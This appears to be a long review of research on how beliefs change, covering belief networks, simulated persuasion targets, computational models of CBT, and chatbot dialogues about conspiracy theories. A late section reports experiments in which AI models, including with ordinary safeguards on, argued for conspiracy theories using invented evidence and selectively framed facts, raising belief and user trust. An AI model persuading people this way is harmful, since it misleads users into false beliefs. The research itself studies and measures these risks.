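Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt tested belief networks more directly in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They used a network to predict which attitudes would change and by how much, and preregistered the predictions for two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. Introne cites their work as evidence that changes spread from one belief to others, whereas Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, cites it as evidence that such spreading is weak. Keskintürk adds that most researchers who look for the effect never publish their attempts, so the published record may make it look stronger than it is.

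In the toy network, a change to one belief either reverses or spreads. Coppock and Green's results suggest that the links between people's beliefs are often much weaker than those in the model. Two beliefs may go together because the same party or family taught a person both, in which case changing one need not affect the other. Correlations alone are therefore a poor basis for choosing which belief to work on in the hope that the rest will change too.

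### How the same evidence can divide people

People's other beliefs can also affect how they interpret a piece of evidence. In September 2018, a US Senate committee heard testimony from Christine Blasey Ford and from Brett Kavanaugh, the Supreme Court nominee she had accused of sexual assault. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later, only 22% were unsure, and 73% of Democrats believed Ford while 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) argue that such a split need not be irrational, because people start with different background assumptions and use them to judge testimony.

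Suppose two parents each think there is a 50% chance that a vaccine is safe, and a health agency then announces that it is. Both parents think an honest agency would be 80% likely to announce this if the vaccine were safe and 20% likely if it weren't. Both also think a dishonest agency would be more likely to announce it if the vaccine were unsafe (60%) than if it were safe (30%), because it would have something to hide. But the first parent is 90% sure that the agency is honest, and the second is only 10% sure.

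The first parent gives the announcement a probability of 75% if the vaccine is safe and 24% if it isn't, so their confidence that it is safe rises to 76%. The second parent gives it probabilities of 35% and 56%, so their confidence falls to 38%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. If the second parent's trust in the agency had been 50%, the same announcement would have raised their confidence to 58%.

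Freeborn and colleagues conclude that a persuader should bring people's background assumptions closer together before presenting evidence. They support this with a simple model in which evidence bears on an assumption, such as whether a witness is reliable, and the assumption bears on the disputed claim. The gap between two people's final beliefs about the claim is then proportional to the gap that remains between their beliefs about the assumption.

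This model doesn't support all of their conclusions. The evidence in it moves both people in the same direction, so it can't produce the parents' opposite reactions. Those require trust to change what the announcement implies, as it does in the example. They also state that a smaller initial gap on the assumption guarantees a proportionally smaller disagreement at the end, which isn't true in general. Given evidence that is nine times as probable if the assumption is false, people who start 9 points apart, at 99% and 90%, end up 42 points apart, while people who start 10 points apart, at 50% and 40%, end up only 3 points apart. The final disagreement does shrink if one person starts closer to the other's view of the assumption and the other's view is unchanged, which is the case that matters most for their advice.

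Freeborn and colleagues used data from 3,051 discussions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Conceding a point and showing empathy predicted a delta, while challenging assumptions and deflecting predicted no delta. Replies labelled as using logic and evidence also did slightly worse, but a language model assigned the labels, and the researchers caution that it may have applied this one to any reply that mentioned evidence.

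They did not control for reply length. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used discussions from the same collection and found that length was the strongest of nine predictors of whether a reply changed someone's mind. If people who concede a point also write more, some of the apparent benefit of conceding may come from the extra length.

### Recording belief after every message

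In most persuasion experiments, people report their beliefs only before and after a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a platform on which they also report them during the conversation. In a typical round, a participant rates a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 then argues for the claim if the rating is 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. The participant gives a new rating after each of GPT-5's four messages and a final one at the end.

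The study covers 255 rounds, with one participant in each. In 106 of them, people discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job. In another 84, they also rated several beliefs related to the claim. Of the rest, 32 were standard text conversations, 24 were by voice, and 9 were control conversations about something unrelated. The personal, standard and voice conversations all moved people more than the control conversations, but all three comparisons depend on the same nine control participants.

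Moore and colleagues looked for patterns over time in the 84 rounds with related beliefs, all about social media making people stupid. One cluster of 44 people barely moved, with an average shift of about 4 points in GPT-5's direction. The other 40 moved by about 44 points. They made most of that change early, then partly drifted back and settled. The overall average, about 23 points, describes neither group. The division into two may be partly an artefact, since the researchers told the clustering method to find two groups. They say that the clusters differ mainly in how far people moved, and that finding finer patterns will need more data.

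They also built a simulated target, a program that stands in for the person being persuaded. It holds a small belief network for each claim and processes every message in three stages:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It judges which beliefs each argument concerns, which way it points and how relevant it is, and whether it appeals to logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
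2. The program converts each argument into a likelihood ratio and updates the network. An argument with a force of 0.5 and a direction score of 0.8 (on a scale from −1 to 1) has a ratio of 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, which would raise a belief from 50% to about 58%. The change then affects the main claim through the links.
3. A language model writes the target's reply, based on the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

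Moore and colleagues compared this network target with a plain language model playing the person, and with a language model that was given a description of the network in its instructions but had no procedure for updating it.

| Target | Human-likeness (0–100) | Replay error | Gap between arguing for and against | Extra movement from mere repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network target | 81.3 | 0.1429 | 0.077 | −0.069 |
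| Language model given the network | 64.2 | 0.1450 | 0.236 | +0.098 |
| Plain language model | 64.7 | 0.1454 | 0.154 | +0.076 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 | – | – |

Another language model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and ratings and scored them for human-likeness, and its scores clearly favoured the network target. This shows that the network target behaves as GPT-5.4 expects a person to behave, but not that it predicts what a particular person will do. The paper also gives 50 rounds for each group, although the human rounds supposedly came from the standard cohort, which had only 32.

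The replay test compares the simulated targets with people more directly. The researchers started each target with a real participant's beliefs, ran the conversation and measured how far the target's final beliefs and the changes in its related beliefs were from human results. The network target did best, but it beat the plain language model by only 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 0–100 scale. Moore and colleagues call this a "pilot signal". The test covered a single claim, and only 76 of the 84 rounds had another participant with similar enough starting beliefs for the comparison.

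All three simulations had a lower error than the human baseline, which uses one participant's result to predict that of another who started with similar beliefs. This baseline is noisy because some people barely changed their beliefs and others changed them a great deal. A program that always gave a moderate answer could also have a lower error, so the result doesn't show that the simulations are more humanlike than real people. A rule that predicts nobody changes their mind would have been another useful comparison, but it isn't among the four in the ranking.

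The network target's clearest advantage was its resistance to empty persuasion. In one test, the persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false. Repetition moved the network target less than GPT-5's arguments did, but it moved both the plain language model and the language model given the network more. In one case, GPT-5's arguments moved the plain language model by 0.3 points, while repetition moved it by 89. Among six persuaders, repetition ranked second against the plain language model, first against the model given the network and last against the network target. Someone who used a plain language model to find out what persuades people could therefore conclude that repeating a claim works better than arguing for it.

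Language models also produced the belief networks. One generated the related beliefs and the links between them, and another estimated the probability of each combination of beliefs. The networks therefore represent the models' predictions of what people believe, and were not fitted to the participants. Moore and colleagues point out that a faithful simulation could help someone develop more effective manipulation, as well as help researchers study it.

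### Language models as stand-ins for people

Other studies found similar problems with plain language models. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. They then had six language models simulate each person. When given a person's actual starting view, five of the six models showed no overall bias. Even so, the average error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.90 of a step on a five-step scale.

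The models changed their views more often than people did, but usually by less, and their rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to people's. All six models failed without the real starting views. Descriptions of a person's age, education and personality could not replace those views, and adding the descriptions to them brought no consistent improvement. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in longer conversations, where errors can build up because each simulated view becomes the starting point for the next.

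Chen and colleagues gave eight language models pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Judging each reply separately, the models were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some were convinced too rarely and others too often, yet they agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so using several models to check one another may not reveal their mistakes. GPT-5.5 did best. Newer models may do better, but Pohl and colleagues found that newer and more capable models were not always more accurate.

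A simulated target can also be harder to persuade than a person. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 showed no evidence that it could persuade a "rational bot" by working out what the bot knew and wanted, but it did persuade people who played the same role. A safety test that used only the bot would have underestimated o3's ability to persuade people.

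### Checks before acting on a prediction

None of the models above has passed all of these checks:

- The model predicts the responses of people whose data played no part in building it. It does so better than two simple rules, that nobody changes their mind and that everyone changes by the average amount.
- It predicts the direction of change as well as the size. Otherwise, a health message may go to the very people it will make more sceptical.
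- It starts from the person's own rating of the belief, and someone asks for a new rating as the conversation goes on.
- If the model relies on links between beliefs, an experiment has changed one belief and measured what happened to the others.
- Its probabilities are calibrated. Of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of changing their minds, about 70% do.
- A simulated target responds more to good arguments than to repetition, and is about as easy to move in one direction as in the other.
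- The tests cover several topics and include a follow-up some weeks later. They also include a comparison group that answers the same questions without any attempt at persuasion, since the questions alone can affect people's answers.

How strong the evidence for a model must be depends partly on whether the person it describes can correct it. A patient can tell a therapist that a prediction was wrong, and the therapist can try something else at the next session. Someone whom a platform or campaign scores in secret cannot do this, so a model used that way needs much stronger evidence.

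## Using models of belief change in psychotherapy

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a short treatment in which a therapist and patient work on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Its two main procedures are cognitive restructuring, in which they examine a harmful belief, and exposure, in which the patient stays with something frightening long enough to find out what happens. CBT is among the best-supported psychological treatments, but only about half of patients with social anxiety disorder respond substantially, according to *Predicting treatment response to cognitive behavior therapy in social anxiety disorder* (Bukhari, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2025). Researchers hope that modelling how the two procedures change beliefs will help explain why CBT doesn't help some patients.

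### Examining a belief and testing it

Cognitive restructuring has four steps. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian et al., 2025) illustrates them with a patient who has made a mistake at work. The patient first identifies the automatic thought, that their boss will fire them, and then considers how it might be distorted. Third, they list the evidence for and against it. A previous boss punished mistakes, but the current one offered the patient a promotion three months ago and kept on a colleague who had reported a mistake. Finally, the patient defends a new interpretation, that the boss may ask them to correct the mistake but won't fire them. The therapist mostly asks questions, so that the patient reaches this conclusion themselves.

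Exposure therapy usually begins with a list of feared situations in order of difficulty. Someone with social anxiety might start by meeting two or three friends and work up to giving a public talk. The older explanation is that fear subsides if the patient stays in the situation. A newer one, from the psychologist Michelle Craske and colleagues, is that patients learn most when the outcome differs greatly from what they expected.

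Therapists often combine the two procedures in a behavioural experiment. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient it calls Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she believed everyone in them was very well dressed and would mock her. She stood out of sight near one for an hour and recorded what people wore. Most were casually dressed, and she said noticing this gave her the courage to start going in.

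Changing what someone believes may not change how they feel. The employee may now be convinced that owning up is safe and still dread doing it. Berwian and colleagues explain this with two kinds of learning. A conversation can immediately change a person's explicit picture of the world, which they use to think through the consequences of actions. Their automatic sense of how good or bad an action is comes from experience and changes more slowly. People rely on this sense more under stress, so an old reaction can return even though the patient still holds the new belief. Berwian and colleagues suggest that vividly imagining the conversation with the boss might help, because it would give the automatic sense something like experience to learn from.

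The earlier paper *A non-linear dynamical approach to belief revision in cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kronemyer and Bystritsky, 2014) treats both restructuring and exposure as belief revision. Restructuring changes beliefs first and behaviour follows, while exposure starts with behaviour. The paper uses three operations from logic. A person can add a belief without changing the others, add one and change whatever conflicts with it, or change an old belief without adding a new one. Each operation disturbs the person's existing beliefs as little as possible. These operations describe neatly what a session changed, but they deal mainly with which beliefs a person holds and less with how firmly they hold them, which matters a great deal in exposure.

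### How abnormal is an anxious person's reasoning?

Moutoussis and colleagues argue that many of the biases therapists often point out in patients' thinking are close to normal, given what the patient is worried about. Healthy people often show similar biases when researchers put them in the situations that preoccupy patients. Even "I am anxious, therefore there is danger around", which CBT traditionally treats as a reasoning error, can be a sensible first guess, since anxiety is some evidence of danger.

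They also question a standard explanation of why phobias last, that people who avoid what they fear never discover it is harmless. Avoidance slows learning, but nobody avoids what they fear completely, and each uneventful encounter should reduce the fear a little. Suppose Susie thinks there is only a 10% chance that coffee shops are harmless, and that if they are hostile, somebody would mock her on half of her visits. By Bayes' rule, one uneventful visit raises the 10% to 18%, and five raise it to 78%. Rodents that have learned to jump away from a shock behave roughly this way. They keep jumping for many trials after the experimenter turns the shock off, but eventually stop.

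Since phobias often don't fade like this, Moutoussis and colleagues think something else must interfere. They suggest that under stress some people stop considering the harmless explanation, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero that no evidence can raise. Susie might leave the coffee shop thinking she had a narrow escape, so a harmless visit would make her more afraid. This is a hypothesis, based partly on gamblers who take a near miss as a sign that they are about to win. If it is right, a therapist would need to get Susie to visit the coffee shop and also find out what she concludes when nothing bad happens.

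### A simulated fear of spiders

*Simulating the computational mechanisms of cognitive and behavioral psychotherapeutic interventions* (Smith, Moutoussis and Bilek, 2021) models how cognitive restructuring and exposure affect each other in a simulated patient who is afraid of spiders. It uses active inference, a framework in which people can't observe the state of the world directly, so they infer it from what they see and feel, then choose actions they expect to lead to the observations they prefer.

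In the model, the patient has to infer three hidden states: whether a spider is present, whether it is dangerous, and what the patient is doing. The patient's belief about danger is explicit, meaning they could put it into words. They also have implicit expectations about what will happen if they approach or avoid the spider, which affect their behaviour but which they can't report.

In each trial, the patient sees whether there is a spider and then either approaches and interacts with it or runs away. Running away causes high arousal and bad feelings, and the patient misses out on something even after reaching safety. A patient who thinks the spider is dangerous expects approaching it to feel bad and end in serious harm. Smith and colleagues set the patient's preferences at −12 for serious harm, −1 for high arousal or bad feelings, and 0 for everything else.

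The remaining setting is the strength of the link between explicit beliefs and implicit expectations, which is the probability the patient gives to things going well when approaching a spider they believe is safe. At 0.9, believing that a spider is safe removes most of the expectation of harm. At 0.1, the patient still expects a 90% chance of serious harm, which represents people who know that their fear is irrational and run away anyway.

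Without therapy, a simulated patient with a strong danger belief and a strong link kept avoiding the spider over 100 trials and so learned nothing. To simulate exposure, the researchers prevented avoidance for up to 200 trials, then let the patient choose freely. These trials stand for moments of continuous exposure rather than separate sessions. The patient began with a 10% belief that the spider was safe (no restructuring), a 50% belief (restructuring that had only created doubt) or a 90% belief (restructuring that had convinced them).

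| Belief before exposure | Result with a strong link (0.9) | Result with a weak link (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probably dangerous (10% safe) | Approaches reliably after about 100 trials, now believing that the spider is safe. Would still expect harm if a spider seemed dangerous. | Approaches reliably after about 100 trials. Still believes that the spider is dangerous, but no longer expects harm from approaching it. |
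| Unsure (50% safe) | Becomes convinced that the spider is safe. Would still expect harm if a spider seemed dangerous. | Approaches reliably after fewer than 50 trials. Remains unsure, but expects approaching to go well either way. |
| Probably safe (90% safe) | Approaches from the start. Would still expect harm if a spider seemed dangerous. | Soon approaches reliably. Would still expect harm if a spider seemed dangerous. |

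Exposure got the patient to approach the spider in every case, but what the patient learned differed. When the link is strong, the patient expects very different things from dangerous and safe spiders, so a harmless encounter is strong evidence that this spider is safe. The patient's explicit belief changes, and what they learn from then on applies only to spiders they believe are safe. They have no reason to revise what they expect from a dangerous spider, so the old fear returns if they meet a different kind and think it may be dangerous.

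When the link is weak, the two beliefs lead to similar expectations, so a harmless encounter gives little evidence about which is right. The patient's explicit belief stays the same, and the encounter instead changes their implicit expectations, in proportion to how likely they think each possibility is. An unsure patient therefore learns equally about spiders that seem safe and spiders that seem dangerous, while one who is already 90% sure that the spider is safe learns almost entirely about safe ones.

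A link of 0.5 was often the slowest, taking about 200 trials when the patient began with a strong danger belief. At that strength, a patient who believes that a spider is safe still has no particular idea of what will happen, so they first have to learn what a safe encounter is like.

Smith and colleagues conclude that restructuring before exposure might work better if it aimed only for doubt, as in "maybe it could hurt me, maybe it won't". They also suggest helping patients to see frightening thoughts as just thoughts, which would weaken the link. They predict that both changes would reduce relapses, but no patients took part. The prediction comes from a simulation whose settings they chose, and they inferred the risk of relapse from what the simulated patient would still expect from a dangerous spider.

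The second suggestion fits the simulation less well than the first. Weakening the link in the model makes a spider that the patient believes is safe almost as frightening as a dangerous one. A therapist who teaches a patient to take thoughts less seriously wants the thought of danger to become less frightening instead. The two changes may have similar effects on learning, but the simulation doesn't show this.

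Smith and colleagues also point out that some spiders are dangerous, so a patient who visits a place where those spiders live needs to be able to act on the thought of danger. People who find uncertainty very hard to bear may keep looking for information until they are sure. Smith and colleagues expect this would make learning generalise less, although they didn't simulate it.

### Why fear can return after therapy

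Some fear later returns in 19% to 62% of successfully treated patients, according to earlier studies cited in *Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders* (2025). In a laboratory experiment reported in *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery* (2025), participants learned that a signal no longer predicted anything unpleasant, and came to rate it no more frightening than a signal that had always been harmless. When the researchers retested them either one day or two weeks later, they again expected the unpleasant event after the old danger signal (d = 1.35), although the difference in reported fear was small (d = 0.29).

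The simplest models of learning can't easily explain this. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, which dates from 1972, a person changes an expectation by some fraction of the error in it:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(R - V_{\text{old}})$$

V is the expected outcome, R is the actual outcome and η is the learning rate. Suppose a patient's expectation of harm is 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, and η is 0.2. Each harmless exposure reduces the expectation by a fifth, so after five exposures it is about 33, wherever the patient is.

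Berwian and colleagues favour an account called latent-cause inference, in which people sort their experiences into different kinds of situation and learn separately about each. A patient may decide that meeting a spider in a clinic is a different kind of situation from meeting one at home. Suppose this patient attributes each harmless exposure 80% to the new situation and 20% to the old one. The expectation of harm in the old situation then falls at only a fifth of the normal rate, and after five exposures it is still 82. In the clinic, the patient gives the old situation a 20% chance and expects no harm in the new one, so the overall expectation is 16. This patient therefore does better than the first in the clinic, but keeps almost all the fear at home, where the old situation seems to apply.

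Moutoussis and colleagues call this overaccommodation, which isn't limited to places. A patient who believes they are inadequate may attribute their successes in therapy to the therapist. They have learned something real, but when therapy ends they still believe they are inadequate and no longer have the therapist.

Therapists usually make sure that a patient is afraid at the start of an exposure, because someone who expects no harm has nothing to learn when none occurs. Berwian and colleagues point out that fear alone isn't enough. In their example, a person who was bullied nervously meets a stranger as an exercise. If the stranger is friendly, the person may decide afterwards that people are nice around the clinic, and remain just as afraid of strangers elsewhere.

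The theory implies two opposite ways to prevent relapse. The first is to change the old expectation directly, using exposures that resemble the original frightening experience and differ only moderately from what the patient expects, so that the patient doesn't decide this is a different kind of situation. The second is to let the patient form a new category and make it as broad as possible by having them practise in many places and with many versions of the feared thing. Craske's advice to make the surprise as large as possible fits the second approach, but it could make relapse more likely for a patient who practises in only one place.

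Berwian and colleagues expect people to differ in how readily they form new categories. Someone who thinks people are entirely good or entirely bad needs a new category whenever a person behaves out of character. Such a patient may improve faster than one who forms few categories, but be more likely to relapse. This would help explain why the speed of improvement during exposure is a poor guide to long-term results.

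But fear may also return simply because bad memories fade more slowly than neutral ones. In an experiment by Berwian and others, participants learned that a scream followed one picture half the time, and then saw the picture repeatedly without the scream. After a break of about 15 minutes, some of them expected the scream again, which the researchers' fitted model explained by this difference in forgetting. A patient who forgets in this way might relapse even if they had never treated the clinic as a special case.

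### How a therapist might use a model

Berwian and colleagues say their modified treatments need testing before clinicians adopt them. A therapist can still use the models within ordinary CBT to form a hypothesis about what keeps a patient's fear going, and discuss it with the patient. The therapist chooses restructuring or exposure accordingly and decides in advance what would show that the hypothesis is wrong.

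| What the therapist notices | Possible explanation | What to try | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is sure that the feared thing is dangerous and refuses exposure | The explicit belief is driving the avoidance | Restructuring, at least until the patient has some doubt | The patient comes to doubt the danger but is just as unwilling |
| The patient says it is safe but still avoids it | Implicit expectations haven't caught up with the belief | Exposure, rather than more discussion | On closer questioning, the patient doesn't really believe that it is safe |
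| The patient stays calm throughout exposure | Something about the setting, such as the therapist's presence, makes it feel safe | Exposure without that reassurance | The patient is also calm when alone with the feared thing |
| Fear falls in the clinic but not at home | The patient treats therapy as a separate situation | Practice at home and in other places | Fear falls in each new place but soon returns everywhere |

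A therapist could monitor progress by asking for the same two ratings before and after each exposure: how likely the patient thinks harm is, from 0 to 100, and how afraid they feel. If the patient's estimate of harm falls but their fear doesn't, more argument is unlikely to help. Some of the ratings should come from outside the clinic, because the two patients in the example above would give the same ratings inside it. The therapist could also ask why the patient thinks nothing bad happened, because a patient who answers "you were there" rather than "the spider was harmless" may still expect harm when alone.

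Trust also affects how much patients learn. A good relationship between patient and therapist is associated with better results in many kinds of therapy, and Berwian and colleagues suggest that patients give more weight to what they learn from someone they trust. Pott and Schilbach recommend that therapists adapt to how each patient relates to people, so that trust can develop before the therapist challenges the patient's fears. Explaining the purpose of each exercise presumably helps build trust, and is also part of consent.

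Some therapies aim to change the general way patients update their beliefs. *How mood shapes belief updating bias in depression* (2025) gives the example of metacognitive therapy, which works on how people handle their thoughts instead of disputing their content. Before using a model to choose such a treatment, a therapist would need a way to measure how the particular patient updates beliefs.

Ianni, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Gone fishin’… for distinct patterns of belief-updating in late-life worry and rumination*, tried to measure this in 83 people aged 50 or over. Participants had to work out which of two lakes a fisherman was fishing in. His position on the dock showed which lake he preferred, and participants gave a new estimate after each of five fish. People who worried more gave less weight to the fisherman's position, although the researchers had expected the opposite. People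 who ruminated more, going over their problems repeatedly, changed their estimates less with each new fish. Neither group did worse at the task overall.

The study didn't test any treatment, and how someone reasons about fish may be a poor guide to how they reason when frightened. Moutoussis and colleagues argue for tasks that bring up patients' real concerns, but acknowledge that these are technically and ethically difficult.

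### Tests with patients

Two recent studies fitted learning models to patients before therapy and again during or after it. Neither modelled beliefs as directly as the spider simulation does, but both tested whether the fitted parameters were related to recovery.

*Prefrontal and parieto-occipital neural signatures of evidence accumulation* (Queirazza and Philiastides, 2025) studied 37 people with depression who took an online CBT course. Before the course, participants repeatedly chose between two shapes, one of which was more likely to win points, and had to notice when the better shape changed. The researchers fitted a model of how each person learned and decided. None of its four parameters differed significantly between the 19 people who responded to the course and the 18 who didn't.

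Brain scans did somewhat better. The researchers used the model to find brain activity related to weighing up evidence, and this activity predicted which patients would respond, with an AUC of 0.66. This means the method would rank a randomly chosen responder above a randomly chosen non-responder 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too inaccurate for deciding whether someone should have therapy, and the method requires a brain scanner. The researchers also can't tell whether the activity predicts response to CBT in particular or improvement in general.

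In *Early reduction in aversive Pavlovian bias as a mediator of anhedonia improvement*, Berndt, Crawley and colleagues (2026) studied behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people carry out planned activities whatever their mood. They randomly assigned 152 patients in England's public talking-therapy service to do a computer task either during therapy or while still waiting for it. Participants learned when to press a button and when to hold back to win points or avoid losing them. The model measured Pavlovian bias, which is the tendency to act when a reward is possible and to freeze when a loss is possible.

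By the third week of therapy, patients reported more pleasure in life than patients still waiting for treatment, though overall depression had fallen by a similar amount in both groups. The bias had also shifted towards acting for rewards and away from freezing at losses. The change in freezing statistically accounted for the difference in pleasure. However, the main measure forced the two parts of the bias to move in opposite directions, so it can't show that both changed.

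The main comparison also included only 60 of the 152 people, because most had dropped out or not completed the assessments. When the researchers estimated the missing results to include everyone, the effects on bias and pleasure were no longer statistically significant. They measured the changes in bias and pleasure over the same weeks, so they can't tell which came first. Most importantly for choosing treatments, a patient's bias before therapy did not significantly predict how much they would benefit.

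Neither study used its model to choose or adjust treatment, so neither could show that doing so improves outcomes. Prediction doesn't necessarily require a model of belief change. Bukhari and colleagues made predictions by applying machine learning to questionnaires, psychiatric history and demographic information from 157 patients with social anxiety. To be useful, a model of how patients learn would have to predict more accurately than such data allow, or identify a change in treatment that such data can't.

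The spider simulation suggests an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign patients to cognitive restructuring that aims either to convince them that they are safe or only to make them unsure, and then give everyone the same exposure therapy. They would need to measure fear months later and outside the clinic. Berwian and colleagues suggest starting with internet-delivered therapy, because it gives every patient the same exercises. Chatbot therapy might offer the same advantage if the program followed a fixed course.

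## Automated conversations meant to help, and how they can harm

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by what believers get out of it, such as a sense of control or of being special. In the single-belief model's terms, such beliefs have high utility, so evidence should do little to weaken them. Researchers have tested this prediction by having chatbots argue with believers. They have also tested the effect of chatbots arguing for the conspiracy theory.

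### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence in a one-sentence summary from 0 to 100. The researchers gave these answers to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to talk participants out of the belief. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

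In the first of two studies, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did, and in the second by 12.3 points more. For someone who starts at 80%, Bayes' rule gives a fall of 17 points for evidence about 2.3 times as probable if the theory is false as if it is true. That is a large drop for an eight-minute conversation, but only 27% of those who argued with the AI in the first study ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning that they leaned against their theory.

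Participants' belief had not significantly recovered when the researchers contacted them again after 10 days and after two months. Even if the 14% who missed the follow-up had fully returned to their old belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points, and most of that drop remained two months later. Among people who called their theory extremely important to them, belief fell by only about 6 points.

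A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The AI did not significantly lower belief among participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, but there were too few of them to conclude much more.

In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out what made it work. The effect persisted when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade without any counterevidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) that the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human. These results suggest that the conversations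 work mainly by supplying evidence that answers a person's own reasons for a belief.

Evidence may not fully explain the effect. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the conversations within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control conversation, and by about 6 points more than among people who read a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about the Trump gunman's motives, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and urging people not to jump to conclusions.

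The later effects were mixed. People who had discussed the Trump shooting with the AI were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt two months later. Those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious about an attack on a Michigan church the following month, but scored slightly lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

### The same method in reverse

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, with belief ratings between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. They allowed it to invent evidence, except in the study of the accuracy instruction. The table gives the average belief shift in points.

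| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with an accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o moved people about as far toward the theory as away from it. The truth had some advantage among those who moved furthest. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But people rated the AI that misled them as more informative and collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more, so high user ratings don't show that a persuader is honest.

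OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since standard GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory 97% of the time. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by roughly two-thirds, in two ways. In about 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it, which lowered belief by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as it was without the instruction. The instruction didn't reduce its ability to argue against conspiracy theories.

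GPT-5.2 behaved much like this without the accuracy instruction. It argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This default behaviour matters more for protection than the accuracy instruction, because a fraudster who writes the instructions will leave that one out.

Even with the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in the conspiracy theories by selecting suggestive facts and omitting their context. Only 6% of its claims for the theories were clearly false. In the most accurate quarter of conversations with standard GPT-4o, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points. Checking claims one at a time would miss most of this kind of persuasion.

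Everyone the AI had tried to convince then learned that it might have used false information, and talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour had risen from 49% to 99%, and fell to 10% after the correction. In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19 points on average, leaving people about 6 points below where they had started.

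This is reassuring about people's willingness to change their minds again, but the conditions were ideal for correction. It came at once, from researchers who admitted the deception and gave the second AI a full transcript. Victims of a real campaign rarely get such a correction. Because the researchers could not ethically leave people misled, the experiments can't show how long a false belief lasts without correction.

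The last study, which compared the four newer models, also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After it argued for the theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe, though nobody actually posted anything.

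### Trials of therapy chatbots

Unlike the conspiracy experiments, which measured beliefs, trials of therapy chatbots have mostly measured how people felt. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a text chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts to use it.

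Symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that users trusted it about as much as they would a mental health professional. Comparison with a waiting list shows only that Therabot was better than still waiting for treatment. Some of the benefit may have come from daily attention, or from expecting to get better, rather than from anything specific to the therapy.

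A later trial gave new and expectant mothers access to a generative AI chatbot, but their anxiety and depression did not fall over a full year, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*. One difference may be that the mothers used their chatbot less than participants used Therabot, which sent daily prompts.

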